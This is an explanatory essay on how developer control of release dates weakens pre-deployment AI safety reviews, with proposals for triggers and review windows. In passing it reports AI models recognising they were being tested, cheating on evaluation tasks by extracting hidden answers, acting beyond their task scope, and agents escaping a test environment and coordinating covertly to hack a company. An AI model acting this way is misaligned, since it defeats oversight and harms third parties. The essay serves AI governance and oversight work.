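# Making pre-deployment review of AI systems binding when the developer sets the release date

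## What a pre-deployment review is and who controls its timing

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an AI system that should finish before other people can use it. The developer, the company that trains the system and decides when to release it, may conduct the review itself or let an outsider do it. Reviewers mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They also look for behaviour the developer did not intend. No federal statute in the United States requires such a review, so American developers give outsiders access to unreleased models largely because they have agreed to.

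The developer also decides when the model is finished, when the reviewer gets access and when the product ships. Even with excellent tests, a reviewer who has no say over those dates may end up reporting on a system that customers already have.

### From the end of training to public release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, went through the usual stages. The first is the end of training. The developer decides when that is, since it can nearly always train a model a little longer and it keeps adjusting the model afterwards. A review fits well at this stage because nobody depends on the model yet.

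The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use a model before any outsider has it. OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend, and "blocking" means that staff have to wait for the result. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that it announced in April 2026. It opened an early version to its own staff on February 24, after an alignment review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic allowed 24 hours for this new kind of review, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. This seems to count against a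 one-day review, but the weeks of internal use that followed seem to have been more useful. By Anthropic's own account, nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and it judged the final one "greatly improved".

In a staged release, selected partners get the model before the public does. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, saying it was not comfortable releasing the model publicly. A review can take place before the first partners get access, or after that but before the public does. A promise to finish it "before release" could mean either.

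Public release is the last stage, and even that can be partial. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It had also slowed the release to add safety testing, after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" cyber level in its own safety framework. Developers do sometimes wait when nobody can make them, but OpenAI itself chose to delay, decided when the delay would end, and set the date at every stage.

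### Who does the reviewing

The developer's own team sees the model earliest and knows it best. It also answers to the managers who want to ship.

A contracted evaluator is an outside company or research group that examines the model on terms agreed with the developer. OpenAI reports internal and external "jailbreak" testing of Astra, in which testers try to get past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's published safety report on Mythos Preview covers external testing separately. Outsiders can find things that insiders have stopped noticing, but they still depend on the developer for access and often for their next contract.

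Government reviewers do not need the developer's business, and they may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company knows. Four bodies matter here:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, has a director who decides which models count as covered under a June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing.
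- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body, through which British intelligence counterparts of the NSA said they had access to Mythos, according to Axios, in *Scoop* (2026).
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

Governments are short of staff and computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI has far less of both than the big technology companies. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, and its chief responsible AI officer described CAISI's contribution as additional technical and national security expertise. Realistically, most government review adds to the developer's own testing and cannot replace it.

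### Seeing, advising and stopping

News reports that a government "will review" a model tend to conflate the powers to see the model, advise on it and stop its release. A reviewer can have only the first of these powers, or only the first two.

Reviewers can have different degrees of access to a model. They might send questions to a model running on the company's computers, or run it inside a government facility. Defense One notes in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) that the "access" the NSA describes could cover several such arrangements. Which version of the model reviewers see matters as much as where it runs. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers find out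 what a model can do when it isn't refusing. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Advising means telling the developer or the public what the tests found. The agreements aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the developer may ignore the reviewer's suggestions. A reviewer who can publish has more leverage, because customers and journalists read the findings too. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the executive order. CAISI lost what leverage it had from publishing. It kept evaluating models internally but could advise only in private.

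Stopping means that someone other than the developer must agree before a release goes ahead, or can withdraw a model already in use. The May agreements, as NIST describes them, provide for neither. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials are not blocking releases, but that the reviews are likely to influence how and when models come out.

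The US government can still sometimes stop a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This is probably the episode that Defense One describes as an export-control dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5, during which parts of the NSA temporarily lost access. The administration later lifted the restrictions. The power to do this came from outside the testing agreements, and its use interrupted access that users already had. Anyone judging a review commitment should ask which of the three powers it grants, and to whom. OpenAI's blocking evaluation includes a power to stop, but OpenAI holds that power.

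### Why a sensible promise becomes hard to keep

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to what it called if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay deployment until certain protections are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines. These promises may not hold, even if the people who wrote them were sincere.

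Some invented figures show why. A developer promises in January that a reviewer will have its next model for 30 days before release. The promise is worth $150 million to the developer: $100 million from customers who sign contracts early because they trust it, and $50 million of reputation that it collects only by keeping its word. Waiting costs $3 million a day in lost sales, or $90 million for the full review window. The developer also sees a one-in-four chance that a rival will release a comparable model on day 10. Customers would then start to leave for good, and each further day of waiting would cost $10 million. In that case the whole wait costs $30 million for the first ten days and $200 million for the other twenty. The expected cost of the promise is therefore

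¾ × $90 million + ¼ × $230 million = $125 million.

That is less than $150 million, so the promise is a good bargain even with the rival taken into account.

Then the rival does release on day 10, when the reviewer is a third of the way through its tests. The early contracts are already signed, so their $100 million no longer depends on what the developer does. Waiting out the window will cost the developer $200 million, while breaking its promise will cost $50 million in reputation. If its managers consider only money, they will release immediately and save $150 million, even though the promise was sincere in January.

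Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their simplest example, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain and the government spends nothing on dams. But once houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams. Announcing in advance that there will be no dams changes nothing, because everyone can see that the government will want to build them later.

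In their two-period version, π₁ and π₂ are the policymaker's decisions, x₁ and x₂ are what everybody else does in response, and S measures how well things turn out. X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the others respond. A policymaker who decides afresh in period 2 treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A policymaker who could fix π₂ at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

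(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected later decision on what people do beforehand. In the example, it represents the customers who signed because they expected the developer to wait. By day 10 they have signed, so the term has dropped out of the calculation and the developer has lost most of its reason to keep the promise. Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments pursuing the public good, but the same reasoning applies to a company pursuing its own. The developer doesn't have to be short-sighted or of bad character to face this problem. It still loses in the end, because customers who can do the same calculation will pay less for its next promise.

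If the rival's model is just as dangerous and anyone can use it, holding back a second one protects people less, and the developer sometimes ought to release. On day 10, though, the reviewer does not yet know whether the developer's model is more dangerous than the rival's, and the developer is the party least suited to settle that question alone. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow to change "in all but emergency situations", so whether a rival's release counts as an emergency should be decided in January.

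### How a promise can bind

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had already examined how someone can make a promise he cannot later escape. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more achieves little, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and gives way. The buyer gets his price through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". For the developer in the earlier example, waiting on day 10 would be cheaper than releasing only if the forfeit were above $150 million.

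Schelling pointed out that such devices fail if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet. A contract often only shifts the bargaining to the third party, and it binds only if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give in. A review agreement between one developer and one agency has the same weakness, since the two can rewrite it whenever both find it convenient.

The risk to its reputation can give a developer a reason to keep a promise, but only if outsiders know both what it promised and what it did. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, so the public can't hold developers to its terms. Vague wording also weakens the incentive, because a developer can always find a reading of the promise that it has kept.

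Schelling also mentions the time lock on a bank vault. A robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the door. Similarly, if the chief executive could not lift a standstill, meaning a duty not to release the system during the review, pressuring them to release it early would achieve nothing.

### What "durable" requires

A review commitment is durable if it survives commercial pressure, a change of management and a change of government. The rival on day 10 tests whether it survives commercial pressure.

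A change of managers can also weaken a promise, because the promise may rest on the personal reputation of whoever made it, and a successor can blame the predecessor. Schelling describes another buyer, an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so he couldn't pay more if he wanted to. A developer can likewise make its promise in a form that whoever is chief executive has no authority to change.

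The third test has a mixed recent record. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and his successor rescinded it on January 20, 2025. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the new administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements in 2024, renegotiated them to fit the new government's priorities. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* finds that the office's core work stayed largely the same throughout, and more developers take part than before. CAISI's right to publish did not survive the change of government, and the office still has no permanent basis in law.

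A review commitment can be durable without being permanent. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. The delay for a review commitment can be much shorter, but it must exceed the review window. If amendments require 60 days' public notice and the review takes 30 days, for example, the developer can still change its policy for future models, but it cannot use an amendment to escape a review already under way.

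## How control of the schedule weakens a review

A developer rarely has to break a review commitment to escape it. It can notify the reviewer late, allow too few days, hand over a version it will keep changing, publish the findings after launch, or decide that a product doesn't need a review. An outsider can often spot this, though sometimes only by reading the developer's documents closely.

### Late notice

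Before it has the model, a reviewer can reserve computing power, free staff from other work and draft tests for whatever the new model is supposed to be good at. If the reviewer first hears of the model on the day it gets access, all of this preparation uses up time in the review window.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received GPT-4.5 from OpenAI one week before the model's release in early 2025. However much advance notice METR had, it could not test the model before that week. Outsiders would learn more from the date an evaluator received notice than from the date it received access, but evaluators do not always publish either. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, released publicly in July 2026, but gives neither date.

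If the dates of a review aren't published, an outsider has to infer from the tests how much notice the evaluator had. If a developer advertises a model for a new kind of work and the evaluator ran only tests it already had, the evaluator probably heard too late to prepare new ones.

### Too little time for the work

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators given one to three weeks mostly rely on what they already have: public benchmarks, simple prompting and standard red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. They can find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of how capable the model is, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or rerun tests that failed. Evaluators with at least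 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, can do these things and repeat each test often enough to trust the results.

The comparison assumes that staffing stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. It draws on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. A direct test would give two equal teams the same model for different lengths of time, but Charnock and colleagues did not run one.

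Some simple arithmetic is on their side, though. Suppose that setting up takes a team four working days, that it can then run 200 trials a day, and that the model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 trials. (These figures are invented.) A window of one working week leaves a single day for testing, and the chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A window of four weeks leaves 16 days, or 3,200 trials, and the chance rises to

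1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The window is four times as long but the team does sixteen times as much testing, because setting up takes four days either way.

Short reviews can still find serious problems. Experts at AISI, the British testing body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. A clean result from a short review is much weaker evidence than a bad one, but it is the result a developer wants to show before a release.

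Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing for the company at the time. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and six months may have been unusual even in 2023. But outside evaluators have often had little time with later models too.

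The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, comes from a critical commentary on the company's safety report. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that outside testers had "only days". The commentator expected that they would have supported the release if the testing had been adequate, so they objected more to the process than to the model. The table compares this testing time with the periods that evaluators and researchers have given.

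| Model | Outside evaluator | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week, with an earlier version | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
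| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Outside testers | "Only days" | *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | METR | No period given; final version | METR |

These few, uneven cases don't show a steady decline in review time. OpenAI gave METR one week with GPT-4.5 and four weeks with GPT-5 about six months later. OpenAI chose to allow more time and could choose differently for the next model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

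Evaluators need more time when a test goes wrong. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, could not produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator in that position needs to build less recognisable tests, which takes more than a few days. The problem also varies from model to model, so evaluators cannot know how often it will occur until they begin testing. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

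METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be correct, but an evaluator whose own tests give no clear answer ends up relying on the developer's. When a report does this, or calls its results preliminary, outsiders have reason to suspect that the evaluator needed more time.

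### A tested version that differs from the released one

A reviewer's findings apply only to the version it tested. For GPT-4.5, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy OpenAI had saved before it finished the model. The released version could have been safer or more dangerous.

Safeguards can change even later than the model does. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem then stopped AISI from verifying that the final version worked. AISI's last confirmed finding was therefore that the safeguards failed. The final version differed from the one AISI had tested because OpenAI tried to fix the flaw AISI found. When a review leads to changes in the product, the reviewer needs time to test the changed product.

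The words "checkpoint", "snapshot" and "early version" in an evaluation, or any mention of improvements since the testing, can indicate that the evaluator did not have the version that shipped. A plain statement from the evaluator that it did is a good sign. METR states that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer restrictions.

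### A report that comes out after the launch

A safety report published after release is the easiest failure to check, because it requires comparing only two dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises its safety tests. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". The card came out 22 days after the release, according to TIME. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its contents "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

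Google also promised a fuller technical report when it made a final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro family fully available. Anyone could already use the model by then. On the day the card appeared, Google had moved the model from "Experimental" to "Preview". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the two as essentially the same model. If only a "final" release requires the full report, a developer can delay it by calling the release something else.

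That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping them. PauseAI, which published the letter, accuses Google in its timeline of violating the "spirit" of one commitment by publishing late, and of explicitly violating another by not stating whether governments were involved in the testing. The letter also asked Google for a specific timeline for future safety reports. This was probably its most useful demand, because a promise to publish is very hard to break if it has no date.

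Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report, as Fortune noted at the time.

When a report comes out late, nobody outside the developer can object before people are using the model, even if the tests were timely and well done. Publishing on the day of release only partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on September 3. Six days later OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health evaluation because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI lists these edits in a public change log, a practice other developers should copy. But customers who decided on September 3 whether to trust the model had only the original text.

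METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, nearly two weeks before the public release, so outsiders had some time to read them. But METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and their review did not lead it to change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A developer whose approval is required can also delay a report until after launch, though METR describes no such delay here. Readers of an outside evaluation should check whether it discloses an approval requirement, but the lack of a disclosure does not show that the evaluator was free to publish.

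### A review that the developer skips

In its reply to the lawmakers, Google DeepMind told TIME that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The same article confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given AISI the model before releasing it. Both statements can be true because Google did not say when the checks took place. AISI could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release, but it had no chance to review the model before deployment.

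According to PauseAI, the first edition of the model card did not mention outside testing, and an April 28 update referred to external testers without naming them. When a developer gives neither a reviewer's name nor the dates of its access, outsiders cannot ask the reviewer what happened. Until someone supplies both, they would be wise to assume that no outside review took place before release.

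A developer can also skip a review by deciding that a product isn't really new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model run with more parallel computation. This is reasonable up to a point, because reviewers don't have time to retest the same model in every setting. OpenAI tested the Pro version separately where it judged that the setting could change the risk. But the developer made that judgement itself, and extra computation can make a model more capable.

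OpenAI has similarly expanded the Astra report. On September 22 it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. When several products share one report, readers need to check which products have their own test results and who produced those results.

### Why developers keep reviews short

Developers have some good reasons for short review windows, the best being that models keep changing until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the version reviewers tested no longer resembles the one released. A longer window can therefore make the mismatch worse. A developer could give reviewers an early version to prepare their tests on and the final version to repeat them on, but the second step works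 only if the developer stops changing the model and waits while they test.

Waiting costs the developer money. In the invented example from the previous section, each day of delay cost $3 million before any rival appeared, so extending the review from one week to four would add 21 days and $63 million. The developer must also assign staff to supervise the evaluators and protect its secrets, and those people have other work to do before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can make up for some lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer samples to reach a reliable result. Extra documents help less, because evaluators in a hurry won't have time to read them.

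Developers also argue that testing can continue after release. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises to continue this search while people use the models and to fix the jailbreaks others report. Real users try things that no tester thought of, so the argument has force for safeguards that run on OpenAI's own computers, where it can change them quickly. The argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound on what the models can do. If a model is better at hacking than the tests suggested, whoever found that out first may already have broken into something.

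Some questions don't fit into a pre-deployment review of any length. METR worries that future models may appear better behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection, and it thinks outsiders could rule this out only with deep access to a developer's internal systems. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. METR listed that work in March 2026, the same month as its outside review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Because no launch depends on them, reviews like these can take as long as necessary, but they also cannot stop a launch.

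### What a voluntary delay proves

The best evidence for letting developers set the release date is that they sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, and it reports that it also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

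OpenAI's decision to give up a major release at short notice suggests that its tests can find a serious problem and that its managers will sometimes act on it. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint", but that seems too harsh for this case, since giving up a major release is expensive to do just for show.

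OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show what its managers would do if an outside reviewer found a problem that they didn't believe was real. A developer that considered a model unsafe would shelve it whether it always deferred to its reviewers or never did. The decision also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful, and those reasons may fade.

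A case would be more informative if the reviewer wanted more time, the developer wanted to ship, and the developer waited. If the developer overruled its reviewer instead, the public might never learn of it, because evaluators often work under agreements like METR's. But developers are free to announce any delay they choose to make, so the public record probably makes them look more willing to wait than they are.

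AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside the scope of its task even when the instructions made that scope explicit, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over similar behaviour. The later model may well have been worse, and OpenAI may have been right both times, but in each case OpenAI decided how much of this behaviour was too much.

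## Start the review clock and set its length

A developer can limit a reviewer to one week without breaking its commitment only if the commitment leaves the dates open. Whoever drafts the commitment should first define the trigger, the event or measurement that makes a review due, because without one the developer can delay the review indefinitely without missing a deadline.

### Choosing the trigger

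The simplest trigger is a planned release. The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner unveiled in July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into commerce, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer announced that September, would also require access before a model's initial release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. But only the developer knows that a release is coming until it happens, and the developer can move the date or call the release a preview. This trigger also comes late, because by then the developer's staff have usually been using the model for weeks and customers may be expecting it.

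Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, gives much earlier warning. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory testing for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. (These figures are invented.) Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the model crosses the threshold after

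10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If training lasts three months, the reviewer has two months' warning before it ends. The developer could give notice even earlier, because it has to book the chips in advance. The data centre's owner can roughly check the developer's count.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss models as capable as those Congress had in mind. A developer might also undercount, for example by leaving out later rounds of training. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the EU's code of practice, instead suggests a light check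 each time "effective compute" doubles. That measure usually counts better methods as extra operations.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what reviewers care about. Warner's July bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Without the words "could be modified", a developer might escape review by training the model to refuse such tasks. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark to decide which models it covers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Developers can't easily tune a model to tests they have never seen, but they also can't be sure in advance whether the order covers their model.

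The main trouble with a capability trigger is that someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. If the developer runs that first test, a half-hearted attempt could produce a low score and no review. The cyber threshold in METR's template partly deals with this. Testers must first try to bring out the model's full ability, and the model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Even a precise threshold may leave it unclear whether a model needs review. A threshold of 24 hours, for example, would have fallen between METR's two estimates of the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

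Developers also change models after releasing them. The American AI Security Act would require a new review before a developer deploys a model with "substantial modifications". The developer knows about every modification and outsiders may not notice any, so the developer gets to decide first what counts as "substantial". METR's template more specifically calls for a full assessment whenever a model's capabilities, behaviour, configuration or "affordances", which include the tools it can use, change materially. A model that gained internet access would therefore need an assessment even without further training. METR also cites EU guidance that treats everything a developer later does to a model from one large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a commitment covered only "new models", a developer could use that definition to avoid a second review for years.

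A calendar date is the hardest trigger to manipulate because developers can't move it. METR's template has developers reassess their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A bill Anthropic has been promoting would have an outside evaluator periodically examine developers and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. But the date isn't tied to any particular model, so it may come a week after a dangerous one is released. Exceptions also weaken this trigger. One exception in METR's template excuses a developer that will release a more capable model in less than a month, so a developer that always has another model coming could repeatedly put off the reassessment.

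The best commitment probably uses several of these triggers. The developer could give notice when it plans a training run above a compute threshold, then submit the model before its first release and before any substantial modification. A review every six months would cover whatever falls outside those rules. Measured capability would work better for setting the length of a review than for deciding whether to hold one, because a bad measurement would then shorten the review by some days rather than prevent it.

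### What counts as release

If "release" means public release, a developer can give its model to 200 companies while the reviewer is still setting up. The June order, as written, avoids this problem. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government's access period comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", and that the public usually gets it later still. A commitment should define release as the first time anyone other than the developer and the reviewer can use the model, whether or not they pay and whatever the developer calls that version.

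Internal deployment is harder to deal with. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware names GPT-5.6 Sol and other, unreleased models, and reports evidence that several agents worked together and left one another messages on defunct web pages and old wikis. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was released to the public that same month, but the other models had not been released.

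A release trigger would have missed those models, because OpenAI was not yet offering them to anyone. A compute trigger might have alerted a reviewer to them, but that would not have kept them contained. A capability trigger usually depends on someone running a hacking test, and these models did their damage during a security test. Even a rule covering internal deployment could have missed them if it applied only when staff used a model for ordinary work.

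The rule for this case should require a check before the developer first runs a model, even in a test, with tools that might let it reach outside computers. METR's template comes close, with light checks before a developer gives a model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it to run significant internal operations. For a hacking test, the check should mainly establish whether the model has any way out of the test environment. It might take two or three days.

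Requiring the full review before any internal use would be a mistake. Developers need to run a model to fix it, and the requirement might have delayed the discovery of Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, which emerged during internal use. A light check before internal use and a full review before outsiders get access seem a reasonable compromise, though someone who thinks a model might escape during ordinary testing would want more than a light check before internal use.

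Some legislation already covers what developers do with models internally. *The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan, includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model in its definition of catastrophic risk. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. These summaries may reveal a careless developer, but sending them does not oblige it to wait before running its next model.

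Lawmakers could instead rely on incident reports. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said a bipartisan Senate bill was well-intentioned but focused too much on disclosure after incidents. He has a point, although incident reports would still help reviewers decide what to test next.

### Starting the clock

The reviewer needs notice of a new model well before the review window opens. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers tell reviewers when they expect training to begin and end and how much compute they expect to use. Developers could also name the evaluators they have hired and state how many weeks those evaluators will have, so that outsiders could later check whether they got that time. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because developers already hold this information. Expected dates might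 help competitors, though, so a developer might share them only with the reviewer or its home government.

The review clock should start when the reviewer certifies that it has a complete submission. If the clock started when the developer gave notice or announced that it had handed the model over, the reviewer could lose a week of the review to a missing password.

Warner's July bill would require developers to provide the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to run it. A reviewer could run the model with these, but they might not explain what the tests found. The American AI Security Act would add information about the model's training, the developer's safety tests and its deployment plans. The developer should also explain which safeguards will protect the released version and let the reviewer test the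 model without them, as developers often do for CAISI.

How much more to ask for depends on what the review is for. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access:

- Evaluators can send the model questions, examine its answers and get basic information about it, which might suit a minor update.
- Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal workings, which might suit a significant jump in capability.
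- Evaluators have full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it, which might suit a case where the decision to deploy depends on their results.

A review that can delay a release seems to belong at the last level, which also carries the greatest risk that somebody steals the model or leaks the developer's secrets. To reduce that risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

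A reviewer could abuse the power to certify submissions by always finding one more document missing, which would let it hold a model indefinitely without the authority to do so. The commitment should list every required item and give the reviewer perhaps three business days to certify the submission or name what is missing. If the reviewer does neither, the review window opens anyway. The reviewer shouldn't be able to add items later unless the tests reveal something nobody could have expected.

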